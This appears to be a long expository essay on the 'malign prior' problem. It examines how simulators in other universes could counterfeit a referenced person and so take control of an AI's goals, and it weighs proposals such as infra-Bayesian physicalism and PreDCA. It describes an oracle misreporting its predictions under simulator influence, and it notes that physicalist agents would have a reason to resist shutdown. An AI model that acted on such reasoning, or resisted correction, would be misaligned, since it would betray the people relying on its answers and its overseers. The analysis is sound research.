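Kosoy calls a prior that omits simulation hypotheses an atheist prior. In principle, it excludes counterfeits from other universes without excluding ordinary physics. A commenter under *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* argues for disregarding simulation hypotheses because they can fit any observation and so provide no information about what the simulators want. That may be true of the general idea that we live in a simulation, but not of a specific counterfeit program, which outputs specific data and a specific answer.

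To omit simulation hypotheses, designers need a rule for recognizing them. But a counterfeit's program contains no explicit reference to simulators, and no general procedure can decide from a program's text whether simulators will eventually appear when it runs. Even in Conway's Game of Life, no procedure can tell in every case whether one pattern will ever lead to another.

A mathematical definition doesn't have to be computable, so a pointer could refer to programs that contain simulators without providing a way to find them. But the designers would still have to define "agent" and "simulation" in terms that apply to any possible physics. If they could do that briefly, they could probably also write the short honest bridge rule that would defeat the counterfeit without excluding anything.

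The definition would also have to be narrow. Our world contains people who simulate things, and in the future it may contain an AI that simulates the referenced person to follow the pointer. If the rule excluded every program in which somebody simulates a person, it could exclude the real-person hypothesis. The rule should exclude only programs that read the data from inside a simulation. Even then, it would not exclude forgers in our universe who build physical copies of the data.

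Another approach is to restrict how hypotheses connect a world to the data. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which examines the risks of using AI systems as predictors, describes the simulation problem in terms of how a model represents the "cameras" whose output it predicts. If the model represented them only as physical cameras in an ordinary world, it would have no simulation hypotheses to weigh. But if training produces a very general prediction algorithm, which searches all kinds of explanations for its data, simulation hypotheses return as a side effect. Even if designers exclude them from an explicit list of hypotheses, they can reappear inside a single permitted program.

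The same work points out that if a model gives a high prior probability to being in a simulation, asking it to assume some fact about the world may not change that probability. A future malign AI could then run many simulations of the predictor to influence what it predicts.

An atheist prior might be wrong about our world, because somebody could be simulating us, but for a pointer this mistake may do little harm. If the simulation follows consistent laws and nobody interferes, a model that treats those laws as basic physics still finds the same person and gives the same answer. Excluding the truth is much more harmful in Ana's case, because the excluded model contained something essential to her judgment.

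### Taking the prior from human judgment

Christiano has proposed learning a prior from people instead of relying on program length or on whatever a neural network happens to prefer. Suppose designers have past questions x with known answers y, and want to predict the answers to new questions. They look for a text Z that describes useful facts, assumptions and models. People judge how plausible Z is, and also predict answers on the assumption that Z is true. A neural network learns to imitate these conditional predictions, and a search looks for the text with the highest score:

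score(Z) = log₂ Prior(Z) + Σ log₂ P(y | x, Z)

The sum covers the past questions. Suppose two texts predict the recorded data equally well, but one describes the recording as the work of an ordinary person and the other attributes it to simulators copying that person. If people give the first text a prior probability of one in a thousand and the second one in a trillion, the first leads by 30 bits. This lead doesn't depend on the lengths of the programs that would produce the two worlds.

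Human judgment can also exclude the truth. If people had given quantum physics a prior of one in a trillion, it would have started about 40 bits behind, and it could easily have made up the difference by predicting the data 1,000 bits better than its rivals. If they had given it a prior of zero, it could never have recovered. People may also be unable to state the true hypothesis or understand its consequences. Christiano wants AI systems to help them judge much larger bodies of text, perhaps trillions of words long. Nobody could read that much, so another model would represent the text, and it would then be harder to tell whether something harmful was hidden in it.

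The neural networks in this scheme have priors of their own. Christiano replies that people can answer a random sample of the new questions, so the network is trained on the same kinds of question it will face in use. But this guarantees good performance only on average. Suppose a network learns from N human answers and then answers 10N questions, with a 1/(10N) probability of giving a disastrous answer each time. The chance that no disaster occurs during training is about 90%, while the chance of at least one during use is about 63%. Christiano accepts that rare failures need a separate solution.

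The sampling method is also less useful for a pointer, because nobody can collect a sample of what the referenced person would conclude after 500 years of reflection. People can forecast those conclusions, and a network can learn to imitate the forecasts, but the prior would have to be good enough to infer the conclusions themselves from the person's recorded behavior. When Christiano made the proposal, he thought it was promising but might fail for fundamental philosophical reasons.

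## Does it help if the AI reasons as a part of the physical world?

The counterfeit in the worked example wins because the simulators can find the person in fewer bits than an honest bridge rule needs. Kosoy proposes to remove this advantage by building an AI whose hypotheses contain no bridge rule.

Her proposal follows from her review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, where she blames Cartesian reasoning for the attack. She illustrates the problem with a story in which seven wizards summon a highly intelligent being to save their world. The being wants to help whoever summoned it, but it wonders why it is the summoned one and not a milkmaid or a patch of seawater. It works out that many simple universes contain civilizations that would simulate exactly its point of view, concludes that these simulators are its real summoners, and does what they want.

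The wizards' world has simple laws, and nothing about it looks artificial. The simulation hypothesis doesn't explain those laws any better than ordinary physics does. It explains only why the being sees the world from this position. A Cartesian agent needs such an explanation because the laws of physics don't determine which observer it is, and the simulation hypothesis can provide a short one.

The conclusion also depends on who is reasoning. The milkmaid lives under the same laws, but she would find the argument less convincing because simulators have little reason to target her. An AI and the person it serves could therefore disagree about whether they are in a simulation, even if they shared all their evidence about the world.

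Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, describe another symptom of Cartesian reasoning. Suppose somebody throws a towel over an AI's camera. A Cartesian agent can describe this event briefly as all the pixels turning black, so adding that the world behaves completely differently afterwards takes few extra bits. This leaves the agent unreasonably unsure what a towel will do. A hypothesis about physics would first have to define the camera in terms of particles or fields, which makes the same exception much longer.

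### Beliefs about physics and about programs

Kosoy and Appel build their alternative on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning for agents that can't describe their world completely. An ordinary Bayesian gives rain a single probability, such as 40%. An infra-Bayesian can hold a set of probabilities, such as every value from 20% to 60%, and judges each action by its worst expected result within the set. If getting wet has a loss of 10, going out without an umbrella has a worst expected loss of 6 (60% of 10). An agent that is part of the world needs to be able to use such sets because it can't contain an exact description of a world larger than itself.

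A physicalist hypothesis consists of a set of possible physical states, Φ, and a set of joint beliefs, Θ, about the physical state and the outputs of programs. The states can be described in whatever terms suit the theory, such as atoms or quantum fields. A program's output is a mathematical fact, but an agent that hasn't run the program may not know it, so the agent has beliefs about it as it does about the weather. Kosoy and Appel use Γ for the set of all possible combinations of outputs. With one program that prints 0 or 1, Γ has two members, and with ten such programs it has 1,024.

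A calculation called the bridge transform uses such a hypothesis to determine which programs the physical world is running. The agent then needs no separate rule for where in the world to look for them.

### A world with one program and one lamp

Consider a world that contains a lamp, which is either dark or lit, and a single program that outputs 0 or 1. According to the wired hypothesis, the lamp lights if the output is 1 and stays dark if it is 0. According to the unwired hypothesis, the lamp is always dark. The agent doesn't know the output and assigns it no probability.

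The bridge transform produces beliefs about triples (y, α, x), where y is the program's output, x is the state of the lamp, and α is the set of outputs that the physical facts leave open. If α is {0, 1}, the physical facts don't reveal the output, and the program isn't running. If α is {0}, they show that the output is 0, which counts as running the program.

A belief θ about these triples belongs to the transform of Θ if it meets two conditions:

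- θ gives weight only to triples in which y is a member of α.
- For every function s from outputs to outputs, replacing y with s(y), deleting any triple in which s(y) is not in α, and then dropping α leaves a belief that belongs to Θ.

The probabilities in a belief can add up to less than one, so deleting triples doesn't require rescaling the others. The second condition is there because if the world isn't running a program, a different output from that program would have made no physical difference.

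The table shows this test applied to a dark lamp and an output of 0. A function s can either keep the 0, which changes nothing, or turn it into a 1.

| Hypothesis | Outputs left open (α) | After changing the output to 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wired | {0, 1} | Output 1 with a dark lamp, which the hypothesis forbids | Rejected |
| Wired | {0} | Deleted, because 1 is not in α | Accepted |
| Unwired | {0, 1} | Output 1 with a dark lamp, which the hypothesis allows | Accepted |
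| Unwired | {0} | Deleted, because 1 is not in α | Accepted |

If the lamp is wired, the program must be running, but if it is unwired, the program may or may not be running. The transform can therefore show that a program is running, but never that it isn't. Kosoy and Appel want this asymmetry because a closer look at the world might always reveal some small feature, such as a second lamp, that depends on the program.

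The transform also handles unreliable lamps. Suppose the lamp lights 90% of the time if the output is 1 and 30% of the time if it is 0. Whatever the output, the lamp is lit at least 30% of the time and dark at least 10% of the time. These minimums add up to 40%, so the probability that the program is idle is at most 40%. Kosoy and Appel prove that for one program with two outputs, this limit is always one minus the total variation distance, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

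The sets of probabilities are essential because if the agent held a single exact distribution, then under the transform, more or less every program would count as always running. For example, the universe would always count as computing 2 + 2, because an agent that already knows the result can't check whether a different one would have mattered.

Merging hypotheses before applying the transform can also hide that a program is running. Suppose one hypothesis has the lamp show the program's output and another has it show the opposite. Each implies that the program is running. But if the agent gave each a weight of one half and merged them first, the lamp would be lit half the time whatever the output, so the merged hypothesis would allow the program to be idle. Kosoy and Appel therefore transform each hypothesis separately, then combine the results.

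### How the agent finds itself and what it can value

One of the programs is the agent's own source code, which takes histories of actions and observations as input. The bridge transform locates the agent in the world by showing which histories that code is being run on. A hypothesis may contain no copy of the agent, one copy or many.

For each policy, the agent finds the worst expected loss among the beliefs consistent with its code following that policy, then picks the policy for which this loss is smallest. It takes responsibility for an action only if the world also ran its code at every earlier step of the same history. Without this restriction, the agent would have to take responsibility for copies of itself that somebody had started with false memories, and it could no longer learn by trusting its own memories.

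The loss can depend only on which programs are running and what they output. A selfish agent cares about the histories in which its own code runs. An agent that wants as many gliders as possible in Conway's Game of Life cares about computations of the game's rules. Kosoy and Appel suggest that human values could fit this pattern, with a "theory of people" in our brains in place of the game's rules.

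They rule out the more obvious approach of attaching values to physical states because a map from those states to what an agent values is itself a bridge rule. Simulators could write whatever that map detects into places in their universe that a short map would read.

This warning applies to QACI, whose programs f and g search physical states for a file. An AI whose goal depended on those programs could reason about its own place in the world as a physicalist and still be vulnerable to counterfeits. The warning also applies to Christiano's box, which identifies the person by a record of inputs and outputs.

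### The worked example without locating bits

Kosoy claims that without bridge rules, malign hypotheses survive but lose their astronomical advantage. In the worked example, dropping the bridge rules removes 500 bits from the real-person hypothesis and 350 from the counterfeit. Only the physics remains, which takes 400 bits for the real person and 450 for the counterfeit. The real person now leads by 50 bits, or odds of about 10^15 to one, whereas the counterfeit led by 100 bits before.

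The 500 bits in the example locate the referenced person, but physicalism removes the bits that locate the AI. Subtracting the 500 bits is therefore fair only if the AI can find the person through their relation to itself, using a rule that is the same in every hypothesis. One such rule is "whoever built me", which would add the same number of bits to both sides and so wouldn't affect the odds.

The agent also has to know its own source code. Kosoy and Appel acknowledge that a Cartesian agent could imitate physicalist reasoning only with a prior that includes this code, which is long for an intelligent agent. Giving the agent its code without counting the code's length seems fair in this comparison, since the simulators' universe runs the same code and both hypotheses benefit.

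However, Kosoy and Appel say that hypotheses that predict the agent's existence with a relatively high probability have more influence on its choice of policy, which can favor the simulators' hypothesis. Suppose our physics had only one chance in 2^300 of producing this AI with its particular history, and the simulators' universe had one chance in 2^290. The effective totals would be about 700 and 740 bits, and the real person's lead would shrink from 50 bits to 40. The improbability of the AI's existence therefore brings back some of the bits otherwise needed to locate it.

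The comparison also depends on the invented 50-bit difference between the two descriptions of physics. In Dai's example, Predictoria and Adversaria have the same laws, and their starting conditions have descriptions of similar length, so the two hypotheses would be roughly tied. But Adversaria would no longer gain 40 bits from running a trillion simulations, because a physicalist hypothesis describes the whole universe once, however many copies it contains.

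Running even more copies could work against the simulators. Kosoy and Appel expect hypotheses with too many copies of the agent to have little influence, because the agent's choice barely changes the outcome if every possible history happens somewhere.

Finally, nobody has defined the length of a physicalist hypothesis. Kosoy and Appel list finding a natural physicalist counterpart to the universal prior as an open problem. So the figures of 400 and 450 bits only illustrate Kosoy's claim and are not derived from her theory.

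### Christiano's two replies

Christiano agrees that removing bridge rules takes away one of the counterfeit's advantages, but he doesn't think it solves the problem. His first reply is that the influence update still applies, because simulators can concentrate on the decisions that matter to them.

Kosoy responds by asking what the malign hypothesis explains about the laws of physics that the true one doesn't, since those laws are all that is left to explain once the bridge rules are gone. This is a good answer about the laws, but it is less convincing about the AI's existence, which simulators do help to explain if they create far more powerful AIs than an ordinary universe would.

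Xu estimated the influence update at 30 to 40 bits. In the 400 against 450 comparison, an update of that size, applied in full, would cut the real person's lead from 50 bits to between 10 and 20, or odds between a thousand and a million to one. An update of 60 bits would put the counterfeit ahead by 10. Kosoy thinks near-equal odds would be good enough for some designs, such as an AI that holds back when its hypotheses disagree. Christiano doubts that physicalism alone brings the odds close enough to equal for that.

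Kosoy also points out that an AI could have good evidence that its universe is simulated. Suppose a study of possible civilizations showed that simulators like to run universes with exactly our value of the fine-structure constant, a number that sets the strength of electromagnetism, and nothing else explained that value. She thinks it would then be rational to reason about the simulators. A physicalist agent would do so too, because this evidence concerns the laws of physics rather than the agent's viewpoint.

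In his second reply, Christiano suggests that an AI could use induction only to serve values it already had. Simulations might then account for nearly all copies of its experiences but little of what it cares about. Kosoy says her formalism does something like this, since it assigns losses to policies and has no subjective expectations in the usual sense.

But his warning about an AI that gets its values by learning a human still applies, with or without bridge rules. The simulators only need to influence what the AI believes the human is, and no longer have to convince it that its actions matter most inside a simulation. A formal value pointer also defines the AI's goal through what it learns about a human, so the reply is more damaging to pointers than to an AI whose goal is to make gliders.

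### PreDCA and the search for the AI's makers

Kosoy's own proposal for an AI that learns what people want is called Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance (PreDCA). For each hypothesis about the world, the AI looks for agents that could have prevented the AI from existing. If any of them appears to be a simulator, the AI discards the hypothesis. Otherwise it works out which are human and adopts a combination of their goals.

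An agent counts as a precursor if it has at least one possible policy under which the AI's code never runs. An engineer who could have canceled the project is a precursor, and so is a simulator who could have stopped the simulation. An agent that exists only because of what the AI does is not one, so the AI can't create new precursors for itself. (QACI's rule about the AI's first instance partly follows this idea.) If the AI later manipulates its users, only the goals they had beforehand count.

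This test has a gap that simulators might exploit. If a hypothesis makes it certain that some agent creates the AI, then supposing that the agent does something else contradicts the hypothesis, and the test gives no usable answer. Kosoy suggests also testing vaguer versions of the hypothesis that leave the AI's creation uncertain, provided they don't take many more bits to describe. She also hopes that hypotheses that guarantee the AI's creation would be too long to matter.

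To infer a precursor's goals, PreDCA uses a measure of intelligence from Kosoy and Appel. It compares what a program actually does with policies drawn at random from a simplicity prior:

g = −log₂ (the probability that a random policy does at least as well)

If one random policy in 1,024 serves a given goal as well as the program does, g is 10 bits. A high g suggests that the program is pursuing that goal. But any program would have a very high g for a contrived goal, such as doing exactly what that program does, so goals that take longer to describe need a penalty.

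Suppose an engineer's behavior serves a 60-bit goal so well that only one policy in 2^100 would match her. Then g is 100 bits, and subtracting the length of the goal leaves 40 bits in its favor. Her exact behavior might have a probability of one in 2^5000 under the simplicity prior, but a goal that rewards only that behavior also takes about 5,000 bits to describe, so nothing is left over. People don't pursue any goal perfectly, and several goals may fit someone about equally well. Kosoy suspects the choice between them could be arbitrary or follow some cautious rule.

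PreDCA must then classify the precursors. Our history contains animals and earlier AIs that could have prevented a particular AI from existing, and PreDCA should ignore these without discarding the hypothesis. Kosoy suggests basing the classifier on the intelligence score, the amount of computing each agent uses, and a rough model of the human brain. The classifier doesn't have to catch every simulator, as long as most malign hypotheses, by weight, contain at least one precursor that it recognizes as dangerous. Kosoy has no concrete plan for building the classifier, and says it needs knowledge from outside computer science. Descendants of humanity who simulate their ancestors would be especially hard to catch, because the classifier might mistake them for humans.

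The AI also has to distinguish its user from everyone else who could have stopped it. Among these precursors, Kosoy's method looks for the one in closest contact with the AI, measured by how much each one's observations reveal about the other's actions. A user can read every symbol on the AI's screen, while a distant stranger sees the effects of the AI's actions later and less clearly. She admits that a cleverly designed simulation might put a malign agent in closest contact.

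### Does PreDCA escape the second reply?

PreDCA avoids the part of Christiano's objection that concerns recordings, because it doesn't look for the simplest program that reproduces a record of the person. Instead, the bridge transform identifies which programs are running under each hypothesis, and the AI infers goals from a running program as a whole. If simulators run a faithful copy of the person, the AI infers the same goals from the copy as from the original, and the simulators can't change those goals by substituting a false answer after the AI has started.

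The simulators could build an impostor from the beginning that behaves like the person but has different goals. In that hypothesis, PreDCA would infer the impostor's goals. But the simulators would still be precursors, because they could have stopped the simulation, and a good enough classifier would discard the hypothesis.

The AI still has to weigh hypotheses about who made it, and each one gives it a different goal. If the classifier misses the simulators, the influence update affects the goal as Christiano says. If the real-person hypothesis leads an undetected counterfeit by 10 bits, the counterfeit has about a thousandth of the weight. The simulators then have little effect on the combined goal, assuming PreDCA rescales the goals and adds them up by weight. If the counterfeit leads by 10 bits, the simulators determine nearly all of the combined goal. The second reply applies to PreDCA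 unless its classifier works or some other argument keeps the weight of counterfeits low.

Kosoy conjectures that two physicalist agents with compatible priors will reach compatible beliefs if they live in the same universe and each can see what the other sees. The human user might then have no reason to reject a hypothesis that the AI accepts. A simulation detailed enough to fool the AI forever would contain a detailed copy of the user, who would find the simulation hypothesis as plausible as the AI does, and the AI would still recognize that copy as its user. The filter for simulators might then be unnecessary.

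In the story of the wizards, the summoned being and the milkmaid would no longer reach different conclusions just because one is a more attractive target. But Kosoy hasn't proved the conjecture, and she notes that it may require the two agents to have similar goals already. The argument would then be circular, because it is meant to show that the AI acquires the user's goals. The AI might also accept simulations that contain only a rough copy of the user, which PreDCA would have to recognize.

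Even if it succeeds, PreDCA infers the goals that people's behavior already expresses, rather than what a person would conclude after long reflection, which is what a formal value pointer refers to. Another weakness Kosoy lists is that once the AI is confident about who made it and what they want, it will defer to them only as far as those goals require.

### Nothing can be worse than nothing

Because the bridge transform can't show that a program isn't running, worst-case reasoning restricts the preferences a physicalist agent can have. Suppose the program in the lamp example is an experience of suffering, with a loss of 10 if it runs and 0 if it doesn't. If the lamp is wired, the program runs and the loss is 10. But the program might still be running somewhere even if the lamp is unwired, so the worst-case loss is also 10 and the agent has no reason to leave the lamp unwired.

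Now suppose the program is a happy experience, with a loss of 0 if it runs and 10 if it doesn't. Wiring the lamp cuts the worst-case loss from 10 to 0. For given outputs, running more computations can never raise the loss, so the agent can act to make a program run but never to stop one from running. Kosoy and Appel call this the monotonicity principle.

Kosoy's example is an agent without memory that can have only two experiences, seeing a red room and seeing a green room. It may prefer either color, but it can't prefer having neither experience to having one, or having one to having both. A selfish physicalist agent must therefore rank its own death as the worst possible outcome, which gives it a reason to resist being shut down. An unselfish one must rank the destruction of everything it cares about as the worst outcome, and can never regard an additional, separate world as bad.

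Kosoy and Appel's loss functions go further and count only the best outcome that occurs. If a good world has a loss of 1 and a dreadful world a loss of 9, then one good world and a thousand dreadful ones have a combined loss of 1. Kosoy and Appel describe this choice as somewhat arbitrary. A sum over programs is also possible, but any replacement must obey the monotonicity principle.

Many people believe that some worlds are worse than no world at all. If the referenced person still believed this after long reflection, a physicalist AI couldn't represent their conclusion correctly. Kosoy and Appel argue that the practical damage may be small. The AI would choose wrongly between destroying everything and an even worse future, but if those are the only options, something must already have gone badly wrong. It might also create good and terrible worlds side by side, though it would usually have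 no incentive to. They add that these arguments need more careful analysis.

They consider several ways to respond to the principle. Humans may not be perfect physicalists, in which case the theory needs an account of Cartesian agents in a physical world. An agent might rank death above the worst outcome because it can never be sure that death is final. The formalism could also be wrong, but the easiest repair would break the rule that a more detailed picture of the world should never make the agent less certain about which programs run. Finally, they mention accepting the consequences. About a year later, Kosoy still considered monotonicity the strongest objection to the theory, and every solution she knew required accepting something philosophically strange.

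### From a finite theory to a working AI

The published theory covers finite sets of programs, physical states and times. Within those limits, Kosoy and Appel prove that the bridge transform always exists and behaves consistently when hypotheses become more detailed. They also show that it reproduces the ordinary Cartesian results in suitable cases where an agent is separate from its environment. They haven't proved that a physicalist agent learns faster than a Cartesian one, although they expect it to. There is also no theorem that limits the weight of malign hypotheses.

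It may be impossible to guarantee in general that an agent learns the right physics. Some worlds contain traps, which are mistakes the agent can't undo, so it can't safely try everything to find out which world it lives in. Kosoy has since sketched a definition of learning for physicalist agents that starts from this problem. It aims for agents that learn facts about computable mathematics, rather than which world they live in, provided they have ample computing power and their computations have no harmful side effects. This leaves open whether an AI given a pointer to a person has identified the right world, and therefore the right person.

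Computing the transform directly is also infeasible for all but very small worlds. The lamp example has one program with two outputs, which gives two possible sets of outputs, four values of α and four functions s to check. With three such programs, there are eight sets of outputs, 256 values of α and 8^8 functions, or about 17 million. With ten programs, α alone has 2^1024 possible values. Much faster methods may exist, but Kosoy and Appel say only that studying resource-limited versions of the theory might require understanding how hard the transform is to compute.

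A practical AI would need approximations, and one commenter on PreDCA worried that these could contain hostile agents. If the AI improves its hypotheses with complicated heuristics, a hostile agent could be in the heuristics and never appear in a hypothesis that PreDCA can examine. Kosoy replied that the AI should use an algorithm that provably converges to the right hypothesis, or at least one that researchers have good reason to think does. This would avoid the problem if somebody finds such an algorithm.

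It is also unclear whether designers could make a modern learning system physicalist. Another commenter argued that programmers won't have such fine control over an AI's hypotheses, since humans seem to learn whatever bridge rules they have. Kosoy answered that programmers do control the range of hypotheses, because they write specific code that works well for some hypotheses and badly for others.

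She also thinks a Cartesian AI could learn to reason like a physicalist, and that humans may have done so when they developed science. The AI would do this by adopting a hypothesis that is itself a physicalist reasoner and whose goal is to remain a successful hypothesis. That might help against simulators, but nobody would have chosen the inner reasoner's goal. To avoid this, designers would have to build in physicalism from the start.

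Kosoy now hopes to base a superintelligence on a scheme called computational superimitation, or a later version of it. She says this should wait until the theory is much more developed, its assumptions are simpler and better connected to physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology, and researchers have tested it on small models. But if there is no moratorium on advanced AI, she doesn't promise to wait for other academics to agree.

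## Can simulators be left with no reason to forge the person?

Simulators copy a person only if they expect to gain from it, so some proposals try to remove that gain rather than make the copy harder to produce.

Deterrence changes the odds only by making attempts to forge the person rarer, and each halving of their number reduces the counterfeits' advantage by one bit. In the worked example, the counterfeit had a 100-bit advantage over the real person, so deterrence alone would have to stop all but about one in 10^30 attempts to make the odds even.

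### Choosing the programming language at random

Simulators get part of the influence update by concentrating on people whose programming language makes the simulators' own universe short to describe. They can do this only if they know which language a decision will use. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* suggests making the language depend on very precise historical data. For example, designers could take every temperature that weather stations recorded in a certain month, scramble the figures, and use the result to pick one language from a long list. These data determine only how the pointer measures length and, unlike a random key, don't identify anybody. Xu hopes that simulators who can't work out which language the data select will stop caring about the decision.

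By his own estimates, this can have only a limited effect. He guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a language that suits a given civilization, so a random choice takes away the 20 to 30 bits that the civilization gained by ignoring the rest. A longer list of languages wouldn't increase the loss, because the suitable fraction would stay the same. Simulators still keep the roughly ten bits they gain by ignoring unimportant decisions.

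In the worked example, the counterfeit's lead would shrink from 100 bits to between 70 and 80. The random choice changes the winner only if the two programs are within about 30 bits of each other. It could also pick a language in which our physics requires a long description. Designers could remove such languages from the list, but the choice from a shorter list is easier to predict.

One of the two assumptions Xu states behind the idea is that precise histories are hard to simulate, which may not be true in every universe. Simulators who can recompute our weather records know the language in advance and lose nothing. The designers could also weaken the protection by accidentally including the same weather records in the pointer's identifying data. Simulators with random input could then fill in the records as they would a random key, at no disadvantage relative to the real person. They could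 go ahead only when the resulting language suits them.

The other assumption is that civilizations in different universes can't coordinate. If they can, a group with members suited to many different languages could agree that whichever member the chosen language favors will act for all of them. The group would then expect to gain from the decision whatever the language, although most members' work would be wasted. Even a single civilization might accept odds of a million to one if the prize were control of another universe's future.

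### A policy of ignoring simulators

Blackmailers have little reason to threaten someone who never pays. In 2025, a commenter under *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* applied this idea to simulators. If an agent would never do what simulators want, simulators who can predict this have no reason to copy its surroundings, so the agent can reasonably believe that they haven't. On this view, malign priors may be more a problem of decision theory than of belief.

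The proposal relies on logical decision theory, in which an agent treats its choice as fixing the output of its reasoning wherever anyone runs or predicts that reasoning. In Newcomb's problem, the standard illustration, a very reliable predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the agent to take that box and leave a second box containing a thousand dollars. An agent that follows logical decision theory takes only the closed box and can expect to find the million there, because its policy affects which situations it is likely to be in.

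The commenter then tried to state the idea formally. Let q be the real world, let q_M be a world in which simulators M reproduce all of the agent's observations O in order to influence it, and let L be the supposition that the agent's decisions take no account of M. The simulators are malign if

P(q | O) < P(q_M | O)

But M would run the simulation only to gain influence, so under L the order is reversed:

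P(q_M | O, L) = 0 < P(q | O, L)

A critic objected that any decision theory needs a model of the situation before it can recommend an action, and that this model comes from the prior: "You need beliefs in order to choose actions." A malign hypothesis is part of what the agent believes about the world, so the agent doesn't see it as an enemy, and any suspicion that its beliefs are hostile would also come from the prior. The critic also asked what L means, since an agent can't set aside the predictions of its own world-model.

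The commenter replied that logical decision theory has no complete formal statement yet, declined to attempt one in a comment, and gave the example of an agent that suspects an evil demon is simulating it and will punish it for disobeying. The critic still found L unclear and suggested dropping the simulation from the example. The agent's world-model would then start to predict that most available actions will be disastrous, and the agent would have nothing to refuse. The critic has the stronger case, because the proposal works only if the agent can identify the simulators' hypothesis and knows what they want it to do.

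The zero in the second formula is also too optimistic. Some simulators would misjudge the agent, and others might copy its world for a different reason and interfere anyway. If one in a million still interfered, the policy would reduce a 100-bit lead by only 20 bits.

Refusing to make deals is not enough either. Another commenter described the attack as a bad trade in which an agent with a mistaken prior gives up its whole universe for a small share of somebody else's. Wyeth replied that an agent considering only the effects its actions cause won't trade with a universe it doesn't believe it is in, and that experience should correct a mistaken belief about which universe it is in. The commenter countered that if such an agent believes 99.9% of its copies are in simulations that reward obedience, it will obey without trading. The agent may already have handed over power by the time the reward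 fails to arrive.

### Who could refuse on behalf of a pointer?

A formal value pointer makes no choices, so if the policy is to protect a pointer, somebody else has to carry it out.

The AI that follows the pointer is one candidate for refusing a counterfeit's answer. But its goal is whatever answer the definition picks out, so if the definition picks out the counterfeit's answer, the AI can't refuse it without abandoning its goal. To justify refusing, the AI would need another account of whose judgment to follow, which the pointer was supposed to provide.

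The AI could instead always reason as though nobody were simulating it. Simulated copies of the AI would still adopt the simulators' goal, but the AI in the real world would find the right person. However, designers would have to specify formally which hypotheses the AI should ignore, and an atheist prior has the same problem.

The referenced person could also resolve never to cooperate with simulators, and an accurate copy would share this resolve. But the simulators don't need the copy's cooperation, because they can stop the simulation when the question arrives and write the answer themselves.

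The remaining option is for the designers to write the refusal into the definition, which might give no weight to any program in which somebody copies the data to influence the result. Simulators who knew this would have no reason to try, but the definition would again have to recognize simulators in any possible physics.

A less direct definition might avoid this by judging each program on what it would have printed if the definition had ignored it. A program that computes our world would print the same data either way, whereas simulators who expected to have no influence wouldn't copy the data. But what a program prints is a mathematical fact, like the thousandth digit of pi. Asking what it would have printed under a different definition means reasoning about a mathematical impossibility, and no accepted theory explains how to do that. The commenter's L also needs such a theory.

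### Would rival simulators cancel out?

Simulators in different universes presumably want different things. Xu considers the objection that their efforts should therefore cancel out, and that simulators who realize this won't try to influence anything. He answers that a few universes probably hold most of the influence over any decision, because weight halves with every extra bit. He adds that civilizations with different values care about different decisions, so a given decision may attract few strong competitors. This second answer doesn't apply well to a pointer, since almost any civilization would want to set the goal of a powerful AI.

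How much the counterfeits' preferences cancel also depends on how the pointer combines its candidates. If it takes the shortest program and that program is a counterfeit, the counterfeit supplies the entire answer and nothing cancels. QACI averages the candidates' scores, so more can cancel. Suppose the real person has 1% of the weight and prefers one action to another by 0.1, which contributes 0.001 to the average. A hundred counterfeits share the other 99% equally, and each prefers one of the two actions, chosen at random, by 0.5. Their preferences mostly cancel, but the typical remainder is about 0.05, or 50 times the person's contribution. It would take about 245,000 equally weighted counterfeits to shrink the remainder to the size of the person's contribution.

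Those figures assume that the simulators don't cooperate. Xu suggests that a hundred simulators from equally influential universes could each choose a 1% chance of interfering. Each would then expect to gain a hundredth of the resources, which may be worthwhile if the resources are vast. If they chose independently, nobody would interfere in about 37% of decisions, exactly one simulator would in another 37%, and two or more would clash in the remaining 26%. Xu expects the simulators to keep to this arrangement because each can reason that the others think in the same way and so will do whatever it does.

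Simulators might also use acausal trade, in which parties who can't communicate reach a bargain by predicting what each other would agree to. They could then all push for the same compromise. Christiano expects such agreements, though he calls this a minority view. Wyeth is more doubtful, but he points out that even if coordination fails, civilizations that run simulations may have similar enough values to push in the same direction.

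Christiano makes a further argument that doesn't depend on cooperation. If competition makes interference unprofitable, some simulators will give up, and the influence available to the others will rise until interference is worthwhile again. He concludes that simulators will still control most of the prior once this process settles. This holds only if they could outweigh the real-person hypothesis in the first place. If the program describing the real person is shorter than theirs, they can't gain a majority, however much they care about the decision.

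### If nobody used the prior

Simulators gain nothing by interfering with the universal prior if nobody bases decisions on it. Xu suggests that humanity's reasoning is evidence of how other civilizations reason, so if we conclude that the prior is malign and decide not to use it, they may do the same.

This arrangement is unstable, because the prior is most tempting to use when everybody believes that nobody is interfering with it. Xu also notes that it breaks down if some civilizations don't notice the danger or can't coordinate to avoid it. In a universe with enormous computing power, somebody could discover the prior and almost immediately start making decisions with a close approximation of it, before anybody had thought through the consequences. If simulators took over that universe, they could use it to gain influence over other universes. Xu doesn't know whether this effect would be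 strong or negligible.

Partial abstention doesn't protect the people who continue to use the prior. If 999 out of every 1,000 potential users stop, the total prize for simulators falls to a thousandth of what it was. Some simulators may lose interest, but the rest can concentrate on the remaining users. The designers of a pointer based on the universal prior would be among those users, so they can benefit from the arrangement only by giving up the pointer.

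Xu mentions that if civilizations do bargain across universes, a utility function that humanity constructed from the universal prior might include some fraction of human values as part of the settlement. That could be much better than nothing, but the pointer would no longer give the referenced person's judgment.

### Matolcsi's simpler argument

*"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (David Matolcsi, 2024) argues that the danger doesn't depend on the universal prior, so giving up that prior wouldn't remove it. Its example is an oracle, an AI that honestly predicts what people will observe. Humanity is deciding whether to go to war with neighboring aliens or accept their unjust demands, and asks the oracle which choice the President is more likely to approve of ten years later. By any ordinary calculation, the answer is war. But the oracle reasons that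 short simulations of an oracle at such a moment take few resources to run, so it is probably in one. It also reasons that the simulators' values probably resemble the aliens' more than ours. It therefore expects the simulators to show it an approving President if humanity gives in, and it reports that giving in is more likely to win approval.

In this version, the simulators gain influence by running many simulations, whereas the original argument needs only one simulation in a place with a short description. Matolcsi thinks it basically doesn't matter whether civilizations can emerge in extremely simple programs, because the simulators could live in universes like ours and run more simulations.

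This weakens any defense that only changes the prior. Choosing a language at random does nothing against simulators with the same physics as ours, because it changes the description length of both worlds by the same amount. In Dai's example, Adversaria would keep the 40 bits it gains from a trillion simulations of Predictoria, although a shorter honest bridge rule could still cancel that gain. Matolcsi's argument is a greater threat to an AI that estimates the answer by considering how many copies of itself are in simulations.

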